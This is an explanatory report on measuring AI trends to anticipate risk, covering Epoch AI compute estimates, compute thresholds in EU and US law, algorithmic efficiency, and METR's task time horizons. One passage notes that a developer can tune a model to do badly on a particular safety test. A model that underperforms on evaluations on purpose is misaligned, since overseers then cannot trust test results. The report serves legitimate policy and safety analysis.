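# Tracking AI development trends to anticipate risks

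## How tracking AI trends is meant to give warning of risks

Tracking AI development trends means repeatedly measuring how much computing power developers use to train AI systems, what the systems can do, how widely people and firms use them, and what harm follows. Research groups, governments and AI companies do some of this, partly to find existing risks and partly to get warning of future ones. Much of the public data comes from three organisations. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, keeps datasets on AI models and the compute (amount of calculation) used to train or run them. METR, also a non-profit, tests how well AI agents complete long pieces of work. Agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time,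 for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

The people who would have to respond to a new risk usually learn of it late. A developer knows in advance how large its next training run will be, sees the test results first, and holds the records of how customers use the product. A regulator or a hospital finds out at release or later. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Milder versions already happen. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the call followed new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

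### The 2021 proposal for continuous measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Cambridge researcher Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments continually measure AI's capabilities and impacts themselves, as they already do with inflation and road traffic. At the time, governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

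Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how accurately a system recognises faces, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. A government that monitors several aspects of AI can also compare their trends. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, for example, that would be a reason to fund defence.

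Whittlestone and Clark's fullest example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM changed its product in response. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic differences. Both audits came after the products were on sale. For years before that, researchers had been publishing scores on ImageNet, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models) made of labelled photographs. Whittlestone and Clark argue that a government watching those scores could have expected commercial use and ordered audits sooner.

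This argument relies on hindsight, and cases where the data seemed to give warning are easy to find once the harm is known. The scores did show that image recognition was getting good enough to sell, but they could not have shown that its errors would fall unevenly by gender and skin type, because a single accuracy figure averages over everyone in the test set. Somebody had to think of that failure and build a dataset to look for it. Whittlestone and Clark accept much of this point. They want governments to pay for such datasets and to track progress on ImageNet alongside harder variants of it (with cartoons and sculptures of bears, for example, instead of photographs), so that a gap between skill and robustness becomes visible. Some fields, such as robotics, lack even a basic series of scores over time. Amazon ran a yearly contest in which robots picked and stowed items on shelves, but ended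 it after 2017, its third year. Robotics remains expensive to test because hardware breaks and no two laboratories are alike.

One prediction made with the proposal was that, if governments ignored it, products would take policymakers by surprise and hurried lawmaking would follow. Two years later Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, described the reaction to ChatGPT's launch as "hasty and panicked". Their description fits the prediction, but it isn't an independent judgment, because one of them had helped make the prediction.

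### Gaps that only governments can fill

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark proposed that officials test products any customer could buy and read what researchers published. Their plan did not require companies to disclose internal information. This worked while developers published a great deal, but in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety.

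The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for the UK government a few months later, starts from this loss of visibility. It lists what a government could monitor, including inputs such as compute and data, documents on how a developer built and tested a model, user numbers, revenue, accidents, and side effects such as pollution or the loss of human skills. It then reviews who was already monitoring these things. Epoch had catalogued more than 500 models going back to 1950, but it depended on what developers chose to publish, filled gaps with estimates, and could not cover unreleased models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, relied on news stories and volunteers' submissions, so it captured spectacular failures better than small, pervasive ones. Annual surveys of the field went out of date between editions, and several trackers were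 run by small organisations that might stop.

Unlike these groups, a government can require developers to report compute and data in a standard form, ask cloud companies for records, and receive commercial secrets in confidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute does not want central government to collect everything, because a medicines regulator understands a hospital diagnostic tool better than a ministry does. The institute recommended starting with pilots: a national register of harms and failures, regular figures on compute use, and a request that developers tell the government before they begin large training runs.

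Mulani and Whittlestone described what such advance notice might contain. A developer would file a report before training a large model, update it during training, and complete it around release. The report would give the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, the intended uses, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They suggested at least a month's notice before training and another month before release. They also recognized that a company that must hand over bad results has a reason to run fewer tests, so they proposed a voluntary scheme with assurances about how officials would use the information.

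A month's warning is too short to pass a new law, but a hospital system or a bank could at least patch its software in that time. The UK government's March 2023 plan for central monitoring of AI allowed more than a year to set up all of its functions.

Developers have since disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal, gives an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition changed its criteria, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Government capacity also varies. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the US government's testing centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

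Some of the missing information can only come from the developers. In December 2026 OpenAI released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others use them to follow progress, as the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Outsiders cannot calculate it for a base model they cannot access.

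### What monitoring covers in 2026

In May 2026 Singapore convened scientists, officials and company researchers to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The consensus they published that July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a chapter on "ecosystem monitoring" that shows how much the scope of monitoring has grown since 2021. The chapter covers the cloud services and chips that models run on, the users who may be misusing a system or being harmed by it, and how people use a model over its lifetime. It also covers the origin of AI-generated text and images, and of the models themselves. Tracing a model's origin matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because a harmful copy may circulate long after its maker has lost track of it.

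The largest addition concerns the period before release, when developers now use their most capable models internally without outside oversight, including to build the next models. In the 2021 proposal, deployment was something a customer could observe. A government that tests only products on the market would now miss the period when a new model is already in use inside the company that made it. The contributors' chapter is mainly a list of work to be done. They admit that even basic measures of this internal use still need developing, and that determined adversaries can get around most monitoring methods.

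### From compute to harm

Chip counts and test scores can be expected to give warning of harm from AI because that harm comes at the end of a chain of causes. Compute makes a capability possible, and somebody then deploys that capability in a product or inside a company. Some people may have motives to abuse it, and others may trust it too much. Harm follows where defences such as filters, passwords, fraud checks and cautious staff fail.

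An indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they think it is informative about a risk. Each kind of indicator belongs somewhere on this chain.

| Link | Typical indicators | Notice before harm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute, chip purchases, planned training runs | Most | What the model will be able to do |
| Capability | Benchmark scores, time horizons (the length of task a model can complete), tests for dangerous abilities | Less | Whether anyone will use the ability, and how well it works outside the test |
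| Deployment | Numbers of users, adoption by firms, usage records, downloads | Little | What users intend and how strong the defences are |
| Motives and defences | Blocked accounts, attempted attacks, time taken to patch software | Little or none | How many attempts go unseen |
| Harm | Incident counts, injuries, financial losses | None for this harm, some for the next | How much goes unreported, and whether AI made the difference |

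A leading indicator changes before a harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. The same indicator can be both: a wave of AI-assisted fraud is a lagging indicator in the country where it happens, but a leading indicator for a country the fraudsters have not yet reached.

Early indicators give more notice of harm but are weaker evidence that it will occur, because more has to happen first. Suppose that each of the four steps from compute to harm has a 70% chance of following from the one before. Someone who sees only the compute should put the chance of harm at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Someone who sees the capability already deployed, with two steps left, should put it at 49%. In practice, the chances are unknown, differ between steps, and change as people react. If banks tighten their checks after a warning and the fraud doesn't happen, the warning will look like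 a false alarm.

More compute improves a model at chemistry, translation and programming together, so growth in compute is a reason to expect more capable systems in general but a poor guide to which risks will grow. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended compute as a proxy for high-risk capabilities, but expected it to become less useful if developers learned to get more from the same compute or moved to specialised models. Capability tests are more specific, but CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of a large expert review, says that the tests developers run before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the world. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers have only begun to describe in detail how AI could lead to a catastrophe, which makes it hard to infer the level of risk from a benchmark result.

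In the 2025 transparency index, companies disclosed least about training data and compute, and about use and impact after release. They tended to publish their tests of capabilities, so outsiders know more about what models can do than about how they are built or what effects they have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for displays that combine leading indicators and go beyond compute and benchmark scores, including how far agents have spread into critical work, because no real-time indicators yet exist that would warn of a rapid gain in capabilities.

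### Fitting a trend and extending it

Many of the quantities near the start of the chain grow by a roughly constant percentage. If a quantity x grows at a continuous rate r per year, its value after t years is x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. Taking logarithms gives

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + r·t,

which is a straight line with slope r. An analyst therefore plots the logarithm of each measurement against its date, fits the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors, and reads the growth rate off the slope. The doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles, is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

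In an invented example, a quantity stands at 10 at the start of 2023, 22 at the start of 2024, 38 at the start of 2025 and 85 at the start of 2026. A straight line fitted to its natural logarithm has a slope of 0.697 per year, so the doubling time is almost exactly 12 months. The fit looks excellent, with no point more than 8% from the line. Extended to the start of 2029, the line reaches 667. But four points are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The standard 95% interval is about 10 to 15 months for the doubling time and about 300 to 1,460 for the value in 2029, nearly a fivefold range.

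The date at which the quantity reaches a given level is less uncertain than that range suggests. The line reaches 1,000 in the middle of 2029. Starting from the line's value for 2026, the quantity would reach 1,000 at the end of 2028 at the fastest growth rate in the interval, and in the summer of 2030 at the slowest. Because growth is so quick, even a large error in the level shifts the date by less than two years, which helps anyone who mainly wants to know how long they have to prepare.

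These intervals reflect only the scatter of past points around the line. They hold only if growth continues at the same rate, and a chip shortage or a better training method can make it slower or faster. The fit also cannot show whether 1,000 is a dangerous level, which has to be judged from knowledge of the later links.

### Identifying, anticipating and triggering

People use the same indicators to identify present risks and to anticipate future ones, but the two tasks need different evidence. To identify a present risk, a tester doesn't need a forecast but has to show that a system fails or does damage now, as NIST did with face recognition. To anticipate a future risk, an analyst has to extend a trend and then argue for each remaining step between that trend and a harm, all of which introduces uncertainty.

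Tracking can also trigger action through a threshold, a value of an indicator at which a law or a company's policy requires somebody to do something. Some laws, for example, impose duties on a developer when training compute exceeds a set amount. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts this with the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which governments rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the most likely. Experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive, but a threshold establishes who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. People must still agree on the value in advance, which is difficult because test scores are hard to translate into risk. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 that would give much of this judgement to a new regulator, which would test advanced models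 and could block dangerous ones.

Developers still need some forecasting, because nobody tests models continuously. Google DeepMind's safety framework pairs its critical capability levels with a lower "alert threshold", which is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The right gap between the two depends on the trend. If the relevant quantity doubles every 12 months and the tests are six months apart, the alert has to come at about 71% of the critical level. If the doubling time shortens to six months, the alert has to come at 50%, and a company still using 71% could have a model pass the critical level between two tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this monitoring system half marks because it tracks only capabilities and no other indicators of risk.

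## Training compute: Epoch AI's estimates and the laws that use them

Training compute is the earliest indicator in the chain that leads to harm, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used it to decide which AI models to regulate. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. Developers of the most capable models rarely publish how much compute they used, so outsiders rely heavily on estimates from Epoch AI, whose database now covers more than 3,500 models.

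### Estimating a number that nobody has published

The database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, explains how to count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts each next piece. One prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is six:

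C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, counted again each time the model goes through the same text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and went through 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than five million times Epoch's figure for the first Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow. For newer models that use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, N includes only the parameters in use.

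If the size of the model or its data is secret, Epoch may still be able to estimate compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. With a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch often has to guess the utilisation, so it prefers to count operations. Large training runs usually achieve 30–50%. At 40%, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 69 days to match Llama's total. If the utilisation were unknown, the same chips and days would give an estimate anywhere from 2.9 to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

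For the most secretive developers, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and reads off how much compute would explain the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects performance, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

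Each record has a label for its uncertainty. Epoch is 90% sure that a "Confident" value is right to within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of about 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports about the chips and the training time. The true value for a speculative estimate of 10^25 could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, a range that contains both of the main legal thresholds. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a law applies to a closed model, although its developer can.

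Trends can tolerate larger errors because mistakes about individual models partly cancel out and the growth is so large. But if Epoch consistently overestimates or underestimates the compute of closed models, those errors won't cancel, and they would distort the trend as closed models replaced open ones at the top of the list.

### How fast compute is growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end.

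In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2× a year and broke that growth into its parts. Chips became 1.4× faster each year, developers used 1.7× as many of them, and training runs became 1.5× longer. Runs will have to stop getting longer, since at that rate a three-month run would grow to almost eleven months in three years. With only faster and more numerous chips, compute would grow about 2.4× a year.

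Epoch also tracks data centers, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures a data center's computing power by the number of H100 chips that would match it. Epoch found that the computing power of whichever data center was largest at the time has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. That estimate is based on only ten record-holders, whose sizes and opening dates are uncertain. When Epoch randomly varied the data within plausible errors and refitted the trend 1,000 times, 90% of the results fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year.

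Construction gives useful warning because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The largest site is currently SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch expects no site to exceed it by much until the second half of 2027, when two sites more than twice as large should start to bring the record size back to its trend. But a large data center does not necessarily mean a large training run. Its owner can use it to serve customers, rent it to several companies, or join it to other sites. Epoch estimates that its dataset covers only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity.

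Chip supply is growing more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 but has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees some further slowing that is not statistically significant. If the largest training runs continued to grow 5× a year, their share of new capacity would have to double every year. Leading developers can take chips from other users for a while, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years growth in their training compute may depend more directly on how many chips the world can make.

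The average growth rate since 2020 is also weak evidence about growth over the past year. The largest training run in Epoch's 2026 summary was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5× a year would have led to a run of nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Such a run may have happened without becoming public, or growth may have slowed. The available figures aren't enough to tell which.

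### Why legislators chose compute, and what the laws require

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for regulating AI by training compute. They point out that a company has to plan its chips and data before training begins, so it can estimate the compute of a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas a test for dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test. Cloud providers can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a test, because a developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test but can't cut its compute without making the model worse, unless it finds better methods.

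Compute thresholds also exclude small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. Even these figures, which assume a rather optimistic rental price and exclude staff and experiments, are well beyond what most universities can afford.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
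| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training, the security of the trained model and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers must publish a report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

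Llama 3.1 405B is over the European threshold and under both American ones. Developers can challenge the EU's presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch estimates to have passed 10^26, came out in February 2025, a month after the federal order ended. The order also covered planned training, so developers may have filed reports under it before then.

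The laws also have to define what counts as training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The EU also counts later adjustments and the generation of artificial training data, and California counts later training too. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, reasoning that later training usually took about 1% as much compute and that repeating the calculation for every modified version would be a burden. Their position was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since put much more compute into later training.

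### How many models will cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run of each future year from spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the sizes of smaller training runs, relative to the largest, would follow roughly their historical distribution, and counted how many models would exceed a given amount of compute. If past trends continued, about 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. If investment stalled after the clusters then under construction were finished, the counts would be about 10 and 61. In an investment boom, they would be about 80 and 528.

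A regulator could face more models than Epoch forecasts, because the forecast covers only notable, publicly known models and counts all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once, for example, although a law might treat them as two.

The count rises mainly because the threshold is fixed while ordinary training runs grow past it. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 new models in 2030 come within a factor of ten of that year's largest run. An agency that set its threshold at a tenth of the largest run would therefore have a manageable number of new models to examine, about a dozen a year. But it would need to know the size of the largest run, and it would stop examining models of a given capability merely because someone had built a bigger one.

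Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* project recommended that the EU add a second, higher compute threshold, with stricter duties for the largest models. They also recommended that the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, use compute trends to plan its staffing, and that a new foresight unit within the office work out which capabilities and risks further growth in compute could bring. Better staffing would help the office handle its growing caseload, but a higher threshold would not address capable models that need less compute.

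### How better methods move a fixed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It improves as researchers find better designs, training methods and uses of data. Estimates of the pace differ, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite two estimates for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the data to 2022 and found that it halved every nine months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the same nine-month halving time for language models.

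Prices offer a rough check on the nine-month estimate. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Chips roughly double their performance per dollar in two years, so better methods would account for the remaining factor of five, halving the cost about every ten months. That is close to the estimate, though it relies on Mosaic's claim about its own service.

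If C₀ is the compute that a capability needs today and h is the halving time in months, then after t months the same capability needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

The table applies this to a model that stood exactly at the EU's threshold in June 2024, the month the EU adopted its law.

| Date | Compute needed, halving every 9 months | Compute needed, halving every 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
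| December 2026 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| June 2029 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

These estimates imply that a developer could now match that model with a tenth to a quarter of the compute, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply. By 2029 the two estimates differ by a factor of more than six, so a legislator who wanted to lower the threshold on a schedule wouldn't know how fast to lower it. The calculation also assumes that progress is smooth and equal across abilities, but progress comes in separate inventions, and nobody has shown that abilities in hacking or biology benefit at the same rate as image recognition.

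Cheaper hardware brings smaller developers over the threshold. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run that cost $70 million in mid-2024 would cost about $26 million in December 2026. A fixed threshold therefore misses efficient models as capable as those it was meant to catch, and increasingly covers companies far from the frontier. Heim and Koessler conclude that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall.

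### Compute that moved elsewhere

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes that GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI because a smaller model from Anthropic was better at programming.

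Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI got more from improving a smaller model this way than from making pre-training larger again, but it hadn't yet found a way to use as much compute for post-training. Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which count toward legal thresholds only if they feed into the finished model.

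Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to estimate. The formula 6ND works when D is the amount of existing text a model trains on, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training material. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from that token takes about six more. An outsider would have to know how many attempts the model made and how many the developer discarded, and companies seldom publish either number. Epoch predicted that OpenAI's next flagship would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but checking the prediction would require the kind of compute figure that OpenAI stopped disclosing with GPT-4.

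Growth in training compute did not reflect an important change in capabilities either. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without such reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Yet Epoch describes the growth in training compute since 2020 with a single rate. According to Globaïa, METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

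Reasoning models need more compute each time someone uses them. A single answer takes very little compared with training, but the total for a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6×. A company can use this capacity to let a model work longer on a task or to run many more copies of it. Either could increase the damage a model does without changing its training compute.

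### Who reaches a dangerous ability first

Pilz and colleagues ask what falling costs mean for who can build a dangerous model. In their account, an investment i buys an amount of compute that depends on the price-performance of hardware, f_h, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that compute into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, and Pilz and colleagues name two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money, including the companies that already spend the most. These companies tend to discover new abilities first and stay ahead even as smaller developers reproduce them.

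Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that cost $70 million to train. If compute requirements halve every nine months and chips improve by 49% a year, the cost of reproducing it falls almost fourfold a year. By this rough calculation, a company with $5 million could train an equivalent model after about two years, and a group with $100,000 after about five. If requirements halve every 15 months instead, the company would have to wait almost three years and the group almost seven.

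Governments could use those years to prepare defences, if the leading company recognises the ability and reports it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the company could also use its better model to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. This is more plausible for software than for biology, where even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

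The delay can also be much shorter, because people can download some models instead of training their own. On Epoch's measure of hacking skill, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large model. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. AlphaFold has been very useful to biologists, but similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

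### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these objections and agree that compute is only loosely related to capability, and even more loosely to risk. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. A regulator who knew only the compute could not have predicted which skill would appear at that point.

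Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should only oblige a company to notify the authorities and examine its model. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's AI law and the former US order both use compute largely for this purpose. Regulators in other fields also use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full risk assessment, and the EU requires special risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler would also combine compute with capability tests and, after release, with the number of users, because a widely used model can do harm that its training compute does not predict.

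This is a good answer to the complaint that many high-compute models are harmless, since their developers only have to do some paperwork and testing. It works less well for models below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to examine. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, leaving regulators time to adjust, but GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever-larger training runs within about a year of their paper. The EU can respond by designating a smaller model individually, but the Commission first has to learn from some other source that the model is dangerous.

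## Task length: METR's time horizon

The faster progress that began with reasoning models in late 2024 did not show up in the growth of training compute, so noticing a change like that requires testing the models. Most benchmarks produce a percentage, which is hard to relate to what a model might do outside the test. In 2025 METR proposed measuring ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in ten minutes, so its horizon should not be read as the time it can work without stopping.

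### Timing people and testing models

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks. AI models then attempted the same tasks as agents, and a program checked whether each attempt succeeded.

The time people needed for a task was a good predictor of whether a model would complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of the time succeeded at almost all of the quickest tasks and did worse as tasks grew longer. METR's explanation is that agents often have the knowledge needed for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Longer tasks have more steps, so there are more chances to go wrong.

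METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts the same as going from one hour to two.

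### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Anyone who hands work to a model usually wants better than even odds. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, t80. Setting σ(x) = 0.8 means that e^(−x) = 0.25, so x = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Then

β(log2 h − log2 t80) = 1.386, and therefore t80 = h · 2^(−1.386/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, shows how large the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons can be. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's early figures of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41. Once h and β are known, the curve can be used to predict the model's success rate at any task length.

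| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by e^(−β), which is about two thirds here. A model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 0.8 would have an 80% horizon of 87 minutes and would be much more useful for short tasks.

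A low β is also a clue to why a model fails. If Opus 4.5 had the same small chance of making a ruinous mistake in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. The measured horizon is 27 minutes, which suggests that the model fails some fairly short tasks for other reasons, such as a missing skill, and that it can do some long ones quite well.

The horizon that matters for risk depends on the consequences of failure. A hospital that lets an agent change patient records needs a success rate far above 80%. At 99%, the fitted curve gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, though the curve is unreliable so far from the middle of the data. A criminal who loses nothing by failing can try again. With a 22% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts at a 40-hour task would give a 71% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts at the same task often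 fail for the same reason, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 22%.

### From seven months to the edge of the test

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of models released since 2019 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR also noted that the horizon might have been doubling faster since 2024, every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this estimate.

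*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists values from METR's chart. The table adds METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the early figure for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
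| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

As the horizons grew, METR ran short of tasks that the best models could not do. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to the shortage of data.

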